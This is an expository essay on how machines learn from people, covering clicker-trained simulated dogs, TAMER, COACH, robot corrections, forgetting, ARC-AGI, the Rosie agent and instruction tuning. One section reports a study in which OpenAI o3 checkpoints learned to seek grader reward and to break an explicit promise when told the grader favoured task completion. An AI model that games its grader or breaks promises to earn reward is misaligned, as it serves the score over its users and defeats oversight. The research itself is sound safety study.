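The most direct way to build a trainable machine is to copy dog training. In 2002 Bruce Blumberg and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab presented a simulated dog that people could train with a clicker. It stored a value for each cue-action pair and raised that value when a reward followed, much as the Rescorla-Wagner rule describes an animal's expectation of reward rising. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, point out that the dog could learn sequences of actions and link them to spoken cues, but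 that its builders never measured its performance against an explicit standard.

Knox and Stone's own system, TAMER, learns to predict its trainer's approval. The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. After each press, the program adjusts its weights:

change in w = α × (h − w·x) × x

Here x is a list of numbers describing the situation and the action, w·x is the approval the program predicted, h is the approval it got, and α is a learning rate. As in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the weights change in proportion to the difference between h and w·x. The program then takes whichever action has the highest predicted approval. If the trainer presses nothing, the weights stay the same, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied.

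People take at least 0.2 seconds to react, so in a fast task the press arrives after the agent has started another action. In one test task, the agent had to drive a simulated car out of a valley, choosing a new action about every 0.15 seconds. The program spread the credit for each press evenly over what the car had done between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. If the press came just as an action ended, that action got no credit, the one before it got 25%, and the two before that got 37.5% each.

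Nineteen people trained the car and nine trained an agent to play Tetris. At least a quarter of each group could not program, and Knox and Stone told none of the trainers how the learning worked. After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers had agents clearing about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best programs that learnt without a trainer eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they learnt nothing in their first 500 games. In the car task, the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

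So ordinary people could teach the agent quickly. But each agent learnt only one task, starting from nothing, and the researchers had chosen which numbers described the game to it.

### Why praise differs from a fixed reward

In standard reinforcement learning, the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, which goes wrong if the reward is praise. Suppose an owner praises a robot dog for every step towards the keys and does nothing when it steps away. The robot could collect unlimited praise by walking back and forth. *Raising AI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett) gives a similar example from chess, where a player who gets too many points for capturing pieces may put off a certain win to capture more. TAMER avoids such loops by treating each press as a judgment of what the agent has just done. The trainer has already considered the long-term consequences, so the program doesn't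 need to add up future praise.

TAMER assumes that the same action in the same situation deserves the same feedback throughout training. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that people don't give feedback this way. The researchers asked online volunteers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided some green squares. The volunteers responded to each step on a scale from a mild electric shock (coded as −50) to praise and treats (coded as 50).

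The dog's behaviour was in fact fixed in advance. For two rounds, depending on the volunteer's group, it walked straight through the green squares, took an unnecessarily long detour around them, or took the best route. In the third round every dog took the detour, and the volunteers judged it by whether it had improved. Those whose dog had been walking through the green squares gave its first step an average of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from those whose dog had already been taking the detour and −10.8 from those whose dog had been taking the best route.

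Reinforcement learning already has a quantity that behaves like this, called the *advantage*:

advantage of an action = value of taking that action − value of what the agent usually does

Suppose the best route is worth 10, the detour 6 and the walk through the green squares 0. The detour has an advantage of 6 − 0 = 6 for a dog that usually walks through the green squares, but 6 − 10 = −4 for a dog that usually takes the best route. Once the dog always takes the best route, that route's advantage is 10 − 10 = 0, which fits the common observation that trainers stop praising a behaviour once the learner has it. Likewise, an owner shaping a real dog's behaviour stops rewarding a look at the keys once the dog will walk up to them.

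MacGlashan and colleagues therefore built COACH, which uses the trainer's feedback f in place of a calculated advantage:

change in θ = α × f × gradient of log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the chance that the agent takes action a in situation s, and θ stands for the weights that determine this chance. The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. Praise moves them in that direction, and scolding moves them in the opposite direction. If a single weight determines the choice between two equally likely routes and the learning rate is 1, one unit of praise raises the chance of the praised route from 50% to 62%.

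MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to train a small wheeled robot to perform five behaviours. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds using features of its camera image that the trainer could not see. In the same setting, a robot trained with TAMER could lose a behaviour when the trainer's praise tapered off. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapted COACH to deep neural networks, with feedback limited to −1, 0 or 1. It matched each response to what the agent had done just over a second earlier, whereas a delay of 0.2 seconds had suited the original robot. Somebody therefore still had to set the delay for each task and trainer.

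### When a model learns to please its grader

AI companies now use reinforcement learning on language models at a much larger scale. People can't judge that many answers, so an automatic *grader* scores them, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests. A model may then learn to work out what the grader rewards instead of what its users want. Nobody can tell which it has learned by watching it when the two agree, just as nobody could tell that Clever Hans was taking cues from his questioner when the questioner knew the answer.

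Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from the testing organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, took copies of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They trained each copy further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewarded the opposite of what some other authority wanted. In one version, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version swapped these roles. The researchers then gave the models a coding task that could only be completed by breaking an explicit promise.

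| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high in the early copy and about 68 times as high in the late copy. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models' choices of coding style also matched the grader's preferences increasingly often. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' choices changed much less over the run.

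The method seems to measure what it should. Højmark and colleagues first tried it on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership, and on short programming tasks it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. But the o3 copies had no safety training, so the figures don't apply to the model OpenAI released. The tests also covered mostly coding.

The result is bad news for training AI systems by reward alone. A trainer who finds that a dog obeys only when a particular person is watching can practise with that person out of sight. But Højmark and colleagues warn that more varied practice may not stop a model from seeking reward, because a model that correctly predicts every grader will also get full marks in the new situations.

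### Teaching by demonstration and correction

A learner can tell from a reward how well it did, but not what it should have done instead. It can learn that from a demonstration, but it still has to work out which parts of the demonstration matter. Thomaz, Lieven and colleagues, in *Interaction for Task Instruction and Learning*, distinguish copying a movement, achieving the same result in another way, and copying with an understanding of the teacher's reasons. They describe an experiment in which children watched a woman switch on a light with her head. The children used their hands if her arms were wrapped up, but used their heads if her arms were free, presumably because they assumed she had a reason for using hers.

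The simplest robots that learn from demonstration only copy their teacher. Their builders train a network to predict the teacher's movement in each recorded situation. Small errors then add up. If a robot makes an unrecoverable mistake on 1% of its steps, it will finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. Additional flawless demonstrations are of limited use, because a skilled teacher rarely gets into the positions from which the robot needs to recover.

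Corrections fill this gap. A person watches the robot work, takes over by remote control when it is about to fail, and hands back control once the danger has passed. This gives the robot examples of what to do in the situations its own mistakes lead to.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, used corrections to improve a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. The model turns camera images and written instructions into movements, and had already learnt from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. To improve it at a particular task, they repeated three steps:

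- They let the robot attempt the task, recorded whether each attempt succeeded, and sometimes had an expert step in to correct it.
- They trained a second network to estimate how far the robot was from finishing at each moment.
- They used these estimates to label each recorded action as better or worse than usual, then trained the model on all of the actions together with their labels. When the robot works, it asks the model for the better kind.

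On some of the hardest tasks, the robot did more than twice as much work in the same time and failed about half as often. It made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. This is a lasting skill, but the teachers were experts at steering the robot, and the company's engineers did the retraining.

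More recent work tries to learn more from imperfect corrections. In *BEE* (2026), a model learns how people usually correct the robot and how much their corrections vary in each direction of movement. Someone guiding a plug into a socket may correct its sideways position the same way each time but approach from various heights, so the robot should follow the sideways correction closely and work out the height itself. The method averaged 91.2% success, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two rival methods given the same amount of new data. *ROVE* (2026) deals with humanoid robots, which are hard to take over smoothly because they have many joints and fingers. It learns to judge how good each recorded movement was, partly from videos of people, so that the robot doesn't copy the teacher's clumsy movements.

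Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieRecover*, needed only five to eight corrections per task. The person takes over, shows the right movement, and also explains it in words, for instance that the robot should keep a mug upright when placing it on a plate. A model that handles both images and text then proposes a small program with a score to minimise:

cost = gate × (correction cost + λ × task cost)

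The gate is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise. The correction cost might be how far the mug tilts, and the task cost keeps the robot from avoiding a tilt by never putting the mug down. Before using the program, the system checks it against every recorded correction of the same kind. The robot's original model then generates several possible movements, and the program picks the one with the lowest cost. If one movement would tilt the mug by 30 degrees and another by 5, the program picks the second near the plate but has no effect when the robot is emptying the mug into a sink.

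Average progress on tasks with real robots rose from 35.1% to 61.0%, and the corrections carried over to new objects, positions and scenes. The original model's weights never changed, so the corrections could not erase what it had already learned. Of these systems, this one comes closest to meeting the nine o'clock rule, although 61% is still far from reliable. The teacher must also be able to steer a robot arm through the right movement and say what kind of mistake each correction addresses.

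Teaching can be less demanding when the task is a conversation. In *Interactive Task Learning for Social Robots*, Tyshka and Louie had 14 people teach a talking robot to work as a hotel concierge, with six duties such as checking guests in and recommending restaurants. Each person demonstrated the job by playing the concierge while a researcher played the guest. Teaching the whole job took about 15 minutes, and most people preferred demonstrating it to explaining it in words. The robot compared a guest's latest remark, and its own last line, with the recorded conversations and gave the reply from the closest match. If it said something wrong, the teacher could add another demonstration without erasing the earlier ones.

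### Where the lesson goes

The traveller's nine o'clock rule can go into either the assistant's context or the model's weights.

When the rule is placed in the model's context, it takes effect at once but lasts only as long as the conversation. The model can also make reasonable guesses about cases the traveller didn't mention, because it learned about flights, trains and time zones in training.

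The software around the model can make the rule last longer by saving a note such as "never book flights that depart before 9:00" and putting it back into the context in later conversations. It can include every note when there are only a few, but with thousands it has to select the relevant ones. It could miss this one if the user says "get me to Lisbon for lunch on Tuesday", which mentions neither flights nor mornings. Suppose the software finds the note 95% of the time and the model then follows it 98% of the time. The assistant would follow the rule in about 93% of bookings. Over 20 bookings in which an early flight would otherwise be the best choice, it would have only about a 24% chance of getting all of them right.

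A short note also omits the reasons behind a rule. If the traveller dislikes early flights because of a child's school run, the rule shouldn't apply during the school holidays, but the model can't infer this from the note. The traveller can at least read and correct the note, so this method suits people who know nothing about the model's internals.

To put the rule into the weights, somebody has to turn it into training examples. One example isn't enough, because the model might learn to avoid that flight, that airline, or Lisbon. The examples need to vary the airport, price and wording, and to include early trains and late flights that the assistant should still book. They also have to show whose rule it is, since millions of other people use the same model and some of them want early flights. The developer could instead keep a small set of extra weights for each customer.

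Højmark and colleagues used about 9,200 documents for each pair of opposing preferences about coding style, even though these preferences were about as simple as the nine o'clock rule. In early trials, models could state a preference when asked but often didn't apply it when they wrote code. After training, some answers trailed off into garbled text. Training a lesson into the weights can also affect behaviour that nobody meant to change. In the early copy of o3, both sets of documents about honesty and task completion made the model break fewer promises, probably because it had just been trained on so much text about honesty.

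### Keeping old skills

The worst case is *catastrophic forgetting*, also called catastrophic interference, in which a network that learns a new task loses the ones it learnt before. Bieger and colleagues note that a tutor can't teach a task in parts to a learner that forgets in this way. This happens because a network uses the same weights for many tasks. Training on the nine o'clock rule adjusts whichever weights reduce the error on examples of that rule, even if the assistant needs those weights for comparing prices.

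One remedy is to keep practising the old tasks alongside the new one, but this requires the old training data and gets more expensive as the skills add up. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed another in 2017, called *elastic weight consolidation*. It adds a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

total error = error on the new task + (λ/2) × sum over all weights of Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

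Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, θᵢ is its value now, and λ sets how much the old task matters. Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old skill depends on that weight. The program calculates Fᵢ by running the network on old examples and checking how sharply its answers would change if the weight moved. The penalty keeps important weights close to their old values and lets unimportant ones move more freely.

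Suppose a network has two weights, A and B, both starting at 0, and the new lesson requires them to add up to 1. The old skill depends heavily on A (F = 10) and hardly at all on B (F = 0.1). Let the error on the new task be half the square of the shortfall from 1, and let λ be 0.1. The damage to the old skill is half the sum of F times each weight's squared change:

| Training | Change in A | Change in B | New lesson learnt | Damage to old skill |
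|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% | 1.26 |
| With the penalty | 0.01 | 0.98 | 99% | 0.05 |

The network learns almost all of the lesson and does about a twenty-sixth as much damage to the old skill, because it changes the weight that the old skill hardly depends on.

The method works less well over many lessons. F describes an old skill accurately only for small changes to the weights, and fewer weights remain free to change as skills accumulate. Somebody also has to decide which old skills to measure, and nobody has a complete list of a language model's abilities.

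Research on *continual learning*, learning one thing after another without losing the earlier ones, has produced many such methods. In December 2026 the leading assistants still mostly avoid the problem by keeping users' lessons in notes. In the robot work, Bahety and colleagues avoid it by leaving the original model unchanged. Amin and colleagues tune the model to one task at a time, so the version that makes espresso doesn't have to remain good at folding laundry. A dog can't avoid the problem, because the same brain has to learn to fetch the keys and remember how to sit.

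### How much experience a lesson should take

How quickly a system learns means little without knowing what it started with. In 2019 the computer scientist François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

learning efficiency = (skill gained × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

If two assistants start with the same knowledge, one that learns the nine o'clock rule from a single correction learns more efficiently than one that needs 500. An assistant whose programmers built in the rule would follow it perfectly, but this would not count as learning.

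Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are meant to hold prior knowledge constant by using only basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects and counting. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on a private set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and that each task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) replaces the puzzles with simple games without instructions, so the player has to explore to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

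ARC Prize's *Results* page shows how quickly the best models caught up:

| Model | Listed in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
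| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The best models also learn the games from less experience than people do. About 500 members of the public played the games to set a baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, a version of GPT-6, needed fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure.

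Astra's score depended heavily on what it could carry forward within a game. At its highest effort setting, it scored 98.6% when the software preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When it could keep only the notes it chose to write, it scored 62.7%. The notes were precise and used a shorthand that Astra invented for each game, but they evidently left out something useful. The traveller's assistant also loses useful information when it reduces a conversation to one line.

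ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes in a game but not the practice it had before, and only OpenAI knows how much of Astra's training resembled these games. The test also doesn't measure whether the skill lasts. A model could master a game one day and have to work it out again the next. Chaser similarly forgot, within a day, most of the toy names she had worked out for herself unless she rehearsed them.

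Some people object that animals only seem to learn quickly because the comparison leaves out evolution. A puppy starts with legs and a nose that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and with an interest in people that probably comes from far more recent domestication. In Chollet's formula, both this inheritance and a language model's original training count as prior knowledge. On this view, comparing a dog's few dozen lessons with the trillions of words used to train a model is unfair, because the dog's total should include its ancestors' evolution.

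The objection is right that a dog's few lessons don't prove it has a better method of learning. But a dog can't inherit nearly as much information as a model gets from training. A dog's genome has about 2.4 billion letters at two bits each, or about 0.6 gigabytes, while a model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes. The genome has to describe the whole animal, so it has room for general tendencies and ways of learning but not for a large store of facts. This difference in size doesn't settle whether the dog's method is better, because even a short genome can take an immense search to find, and the formula doesn't count that search.

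By the time the owner or the traveller starts teaching, however, evolution and breeders have already prepared the dog, and a company has already trained the model. Users notice how much effort the next lesson takes and how long the learning lasts. A language model needs one sentence to pick up a rule that no dog could learn, while Chaser needed four to five hours of training per toy name. But with practice Chaser kept the names in her own memory, whereas the assistant's rule lasts only as long as its software stores the note and finds it again.

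## Taskability: taking on a new task when told

The traveller who taught an assistant never to book early flights will mostly want it to do other things, such as finding a hotel near a conference or moving a dinner to a quieter restaurant. Nobody will have practised these tasks with it first. Each request will be a sentence or two, with only a small part of what the assistant needs to know.

### From a command to a finished job

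Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the knife in the drawer next to the fridge. The robot has to do six things:

- Understand the words. The sentence asks it to move one object to a new place.
- Link the words to things in the room. It has to find the right knife and the right drawer.
- Work out the goal and its limits. The knife should end up inside a closed drawer, and the robot shouldn't swing the blade past anyone on the way.
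- Plan. The drawer has to be open before the knife can go in.
- Act, and adjust if the knife slips or the drawer sticks.
- Recognise that the job is done, and stop.

A robot that gets each of these right 95% of the time, independently, will carry out only about 74% of commands.

*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) lists seven ways in which people pick out an object. They name its type ("the microwave") or a visible property ("the green mug"), point at it ("this potato"), relate it to something else ("the drawer next to the fridge"), count ("the third drawer down"), or say what it is for ("the silverware drawer"). They also rely on the conversation, as when "the knife" means the one they used a moment ago. Verbs are just as hard to interpret, because "cook" covers tasks as different as cooking a potato and cooking dinner for several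 people.

Wray, Taatgen and colleagues, in *Functional Knowledge Requirements for Interactive Task Learning*, describe a task as something with a goal and several steps that takes minutes to hours and that a person can explain or demonstrate. How an agent knows when to stop depends on the kind of goal. Some goals are states to reach, such as the knife being in the drawer, while others are states to maintain. A robot that monitors a space station for leaks is never finished, so it needs to know who can relieve it.

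### Learning what the task is

Most machine learning research skips the early steps, because the builders define the task and the system only learns to do it well. Laird and colleagues illustrate the difference with chess. If a program enforces the rules and lists the legal moves, an agent can play a legal game by choosing from the list at random. It may learn to play well, but it will never learn a full description of chess that it could pass on to someone else. An agent with a physical board has to know for itself which moves are legal, when it can castle and when the game is over.

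In *interactive task learning*, the agent gets that kind of knowledge from a conversation with a teacher, usually while attempting the task. It has to learn from every remark, because people won't repeat themselves hundreds of times, and it has to do so without a noticeable delay. For these reasons, Laird and colleagues doubted in 2017 that deep learning or reinforcement learning would be the core method.

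### Rosie and the Tower of Hanoi

Laird's group at the University of Michigan built an agent of this kind called Rosie. It runs on Soar, a cognitive architecture that stores skills as if-then rules and has separate memories for facts and past events. According to *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning*, by Laird, Mohan and colleagues, Rosie starts with a few basic actions, such as picking up a block or moving down a hallway. It also starts with the knowledge that objects have colours, sizes and shapes, and it can recognise some simple spatial relations, but it has no knowledge of any games.

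In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Rosie's robot arm was too clumsy for disks and pegs, so Kirk, Mininger and Laird, in *A Demonstration of Interactive Task Learning*, used three blocks of different sizes and three marked locations. The teacher typed three sentences. One named the puzzle, another allowed Rosie to move any clear block onto a larger clear object, and the last described the goal, which was to stack the blocks on the blue location with the largest at the bottom and the smallest on top.

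If Rosie doesn't know the word "clear", it asks for a definition, and the teacher might reply that an object is clear if it isn't below anything. Rosie then turns each sentence into a set of tests. Kirk and Laird (2019), in *Learning Hierarchical Symbolic Representations to Support Interactive Task Learning and Knowledge Transfer*, show what it stores for a slightly different wording of the goal:

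goal(x₁, x₂, x₃) = small(x₁) and medium(x₂) and large(x₃) and on(x₁, x₂) and below(x₃, x₂)

The x's are slots that any object can fill. Rosie tests the sizes first, then checks relations only between the objects that passed. In the 2019 version, the teacher sets up an example of the finished puzzle beforehand. If no objects in the example pass every test, the problem must be Rosie's understanding of the words, so it looks for the test that failed and asks about that word.

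The teacher doesn't have to know how to solve the puzzle, because Rosie finds the solution itself. It tries out moves internally until it reaches an arrangement that passes the goal test, then carries out the plan with its arm. The search took one second. Three blocks on three locations can form only 27 legal arrangements, and moving the whole stack takes at least seven moves.

New words can build on one another. When Rosie learnt noughts and crosses, the teacher described the goal as three captured locations in a line. Rosie asked what "captured" meant and learnt that a location is captured if it is below a red block. Four locations in the example were captured, so Rosie formed the four possible sets of three, asked what "in a line" meant, and found the one set that was in a line. It could then use "three in a row" in other games without another lesson.

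A word can also mean different things in different games. Rosie had learnt from one puzzle that a clear location has nothing on it, and from another that it has no mark. When a teacher used "clear" in a third game, both meanings fitted the example on the board. Rosie counted the clear locations under each meaning and asked, "How many clear locations are there one or five?" The teacher answered that there was one, which showed Rosie which meaning was intended. The teacher corrected Rosie's understanding without inspecting its internals or knowing that it had stored two definitions.

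Kirk and Laird taught Rosie 40 games and puzzles in 1,000 random orders, and it learnt all of them correctly every time. Later games took fewer words to teach if they shared ideas with earlier ones. Killer Sudoku, a variant with extra rules about sums, needed less than a third as many words when taught last as when taught first. But the teacher was a script, written by people who knew which sentences Rosie could understand, so the experiment is much better evidence of how well Rosie learns from suitable sentences than of how well an ordinary person could teach it. The scripts also gave each word only one meaning, so the evidence on ambiguous words comes from a few worked cases.

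### Errands, and Rosie's limits

Rosie learns errands in a similar way. In *Interactively Learning a Blend of Goal-Based and Procedural Tasks* (Mininger and Laird, 2018), a teacher tells Rosie to discard the soda. Rosie hasn't learned the verb "discard", so it asks for the goal, and the teacher replies that the soda should be in the garbage. Rosie can't find a complete plan, so it asks what to do next, and the teacher tells it to pick up the soda. Rosie then works out the rest itself, approaches the garbage, puts the soda in and says it is ready for a new task.

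Afterwards Rosie reviews its actions, works out why each one helped, and stores the result as rules. One rule says, in effect, that if the task is to discard an object and Rosie is holding it next to the garbage, Rosie should put it in. The rule applies to any object because the soda was part of the command, but the garbage is fixed as the destination because it appeared only in the goal. Rosie can therefore discard a newspaper without another lesson. It can also use the goal to plan an extra step if the garbage is out of sight.

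Some tasks have no end state to aim for. A tour of an office building, for example, leaves everything where it was. Rosie stores these tasks as lists of steps, such as going to the main office and saying what it is. A list is easy to teach but brittle, because an agent that doesn't know what each step is for can't replace one that fails. Mininger and Laird therefore let Rosie plan where it understands the effects of its actions and follow the list where it doesn't.

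By the end of the 2010s, Rosie could learn over forty games and puzzles, simple cooking tasks, and errands such as fetching, delivering and passing on messages. In *A Demonstration of Compositional, Hierarchical Interactive Task Learning* (Mininger and Laird, 2022), it learnt to patrol a simulated barracks in a single training session. It had to inspect rooms, tidy up, report fires and stop when someone relieved it. The patrol task required loops and conditions, which the 2018 version could not learn.

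Rosie could combine the movements its builders supplied but could not learn new ones. It relied on accurate perception and a fairly stable environment. It also treated every instruction as correct, which is risky with a novice teacher.

Rosie's other limit was the English it could process. In one dialogue in *Grounding Language for Interactive Task Learning* (Lindes, Mininger and colleagues), Rosie can't find Alice and asks for help, and the teacher replies, "Think of an office for Alice." Few people would say that unless they had learnt which sentences Rosie could process. Lindes and Skiker, working in the same line of research, concluded that the language of such agents was too limited for real users. A teacher didn't have to understand Soar but did have to learn Rosie's grammar, so Rosie only partly met the requirement that non-experts be able to direct it.

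### How language models learnt to take instructions

A language model is first trained to predict the next word of a text. This gives it a large vocabulary and much general knowledge, but doesn't train it to follow instructions. If someone asks such a model for a polite note to a noisy neighbour, it may produce another writing exercise instead of the note, because requests like that often appear in lists of exercises.

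*Instruction training* changes this. In the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022, people first wrote good responses to a range of requests, and the model trained on them. People then compared several of the model's responses to the same request, and a second network learnt to give each response a score r that predicted their choices:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

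If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that people choose A is 73%. If they choose A more often than that, training widens the gap between the scores. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the model's weights so that its responses earned higher scores.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. The figure was 71% when GPT-3 was first given some examples of the desired behaviour. People who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences. InstructGPT also followed explicit limits in the request more often. These results measure which response people preferred, not whether the model completed the task, but they mark the point at which someone could give a model a task in ordinary language without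 having to phrase it as text to be continued.

Despite the doubts of 2017, deep learning produced systems that can learn a task from a one-sentence instruction. They can do this because they have already trained on an enormous number of examples before the user gives the instruction. The doubts about lasting learning were better founded.

Language models provided Rosie's line of research with a source of ordinary English and everyday knowledge. Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, gave a successor of Rosie three jobs in a simulated building: tidying a kitchen, storing groceries and clearing a desk. Previously, a person would have had to state the goal for each object. This agent instead prompted a language model for several possible goals, then checked each one for words the agent couldn't interpret and objects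 it couldn't see or move. If a goal was to put the dish rack in a cabinet, for example, the agent could prompt the model again, adding that the rack could not be grabbed. The agent then used the language model to pick the most reasonable of the remaining goals.

Working alone, the agent put between 77% and 94% of the objects where the user wanted them, depending on the job. With an earlier method that lacked these checks, the range was 35% to 66%. When the agent also asked the user to approve each goal, it reached 100%, and the user mostly had to answer only yes or no. It could later repeat the job without help from the user or the language model.

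In this division of labour, the language model supplies common sense about mugs and cupboards, while the agent keeps a permanent goal and can check the room to see whether it has been met. A language model working alone has no separate goal test, so its judgement that a job is finished may be wrong, like any of its other outputs. Li and colleagues' business agents made this kind of mistake when they carried on after a failed step as if it had worked. Most commercial developers have nevertheless put the language model at the centre, because it can attempt far more tasks than anyone has taught a system like Rosie.

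### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Some household robots now take commands that combine several of the forms on Lindes and Skiker's list. In *Matic's Robot Vacuum Will See (and Hear) You Now*, Davis (2026) tested a vacuum cleaner that uses Google's Gemini to interpret speech. Its owner can ask it to vacuum the dining room rug and then mop the bedroom floor, or point at a spot and say "clean this". When Davis asked it to follow him, it had more trouble carrying out the command than interpreting it, because it easily lost track of him at corners and chairs.

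Robots with arms can do a much wider range of tasks. In Physical Intelligence's tests of its 2025 model, π0.5, on tasks similar to its training, the robot followed the instruction 86% of the time and completed the task 83% of the time. A version trained without recordings from stationary robots in many other homes followed instructions only 66% of the time. Leaving out pictures and text from the web made no difference to how often the robot followed instructions, perhaps because the tests involved familiar kinds of task.

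*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's successor, which handles some of the six steps with separate parts. One part turns a command such as "clean the kitchen" into a smaller one, such as "open the fridge door". Another generates a picture of how the scene should look after that step, which specifies details the command leaves out, such as how to grip the handle. The main model then produces the movements. According to the paper, earlier models of this type often had difficulty following even the instructions they were trained on, whereas π0.7 can follow varied instructions in kitchens and bedrooms that are new to it.

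Physical Intelligence also tried π0.7 on appliances for which it had not collected demonstrations. *π0.7* (2026) reports that when someone told the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made some false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After several such sessions, the researchers used the spoken instructions to train the part that breaks a command into steps, without anyone having to steer the robot's arms. The robot could then do the job from a single command. The company searched the training data for similar examples and found only two of its own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some data from a public collection.

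The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, Shi, one of the researchers, describes an early air fryer experiment that succeeded 5% of the time. After about half an hour of work on how to explain the task, the success rate was 95%. It is encouraging that the robot was clearly capable of the job all along. But the people who found the right words had built the system, and an owner whose robot failed 19 times out of 20 would probably conclude that it couldn't use an air fryer. π0.7 has a milder form of Rosie's problem with grammar, but the problem is harder to notice because Rosie at least asked about words it didn't know.

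In 2026, the robotics company Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 unfamiliar homes on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that they succeeded in 56% of trials, where success meant finishing the whole task. A version trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour succeeded in 9%, which is good evidence that varied data helps robots to work in new places. Figure's lower percentage does not show that its robots are worse than π0.5, because the tasks and the scoring were different.

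A robot that succeeds at making the bed 56% of the time isn't yet much help if someone has to check every bed. Companies are starting to sell robot housework anyway. In *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, Frandino (2026) reports on a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoid robots for a home cleaning service.

### Agents that act through a user's accounts

An agent that works only with software avoids much of this difficulty. Laird and colleagues point out that a virtual assistant has little uncertainty about what it perceives or what its actions do. For example, an email has either been sent or not, whereas an object can slip from a robot's gripper. Yet when Wray and colleagues discussed Siri, Google Now and Alexa at the end of the 2010s, these assistants could do only the jobs their makers had programmed, such as adding a calendar entry.

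Personal agents are no longer restricted in this way. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for customers on its more expensive plans, and on December 2 opened them to those paying $20 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that a Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through any accounts its user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that over 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's competing agent, in six weeks (*Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, CNA, October 2026). That figure suggests demand for such agents, but it doesn't measure how often Muse does what its users ask.

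Dots can also act without waiting for a command, which goes beyond taskability as Langley and colleagues defined it. An agent that starts a job without being told to has to work out whether its user wants the job done at all.

### What the words leave out

Suppose the traveller falls ill and tells the assistant to cancel all of Thursday's appointments, one of which is with a doctor. An assistant that cancels them all follows the instruction literally but defeats its purpose. Rosie's goal for discarding the soda has the same weakness, because a full, open can that leaks through the bottom of the bin satisfies it as well as an empty can does.

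People can't solve this by spelling out every limit, just as specialists couldn't write down everything a medical program needed to know. The problem also grows with the agent's abilities. Rosie had few ways to reach a goal, and its teacher was usually watching. An agent with access to email and a bank card has many more ways to satisfy a request, including some its user would never have considered.

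The agent can guess what the user meant, or it can ask. Let p be the chance that its best guess is right, L the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and q the cost of interrupting the user. Asking is better when:

(1 − p) × L > q

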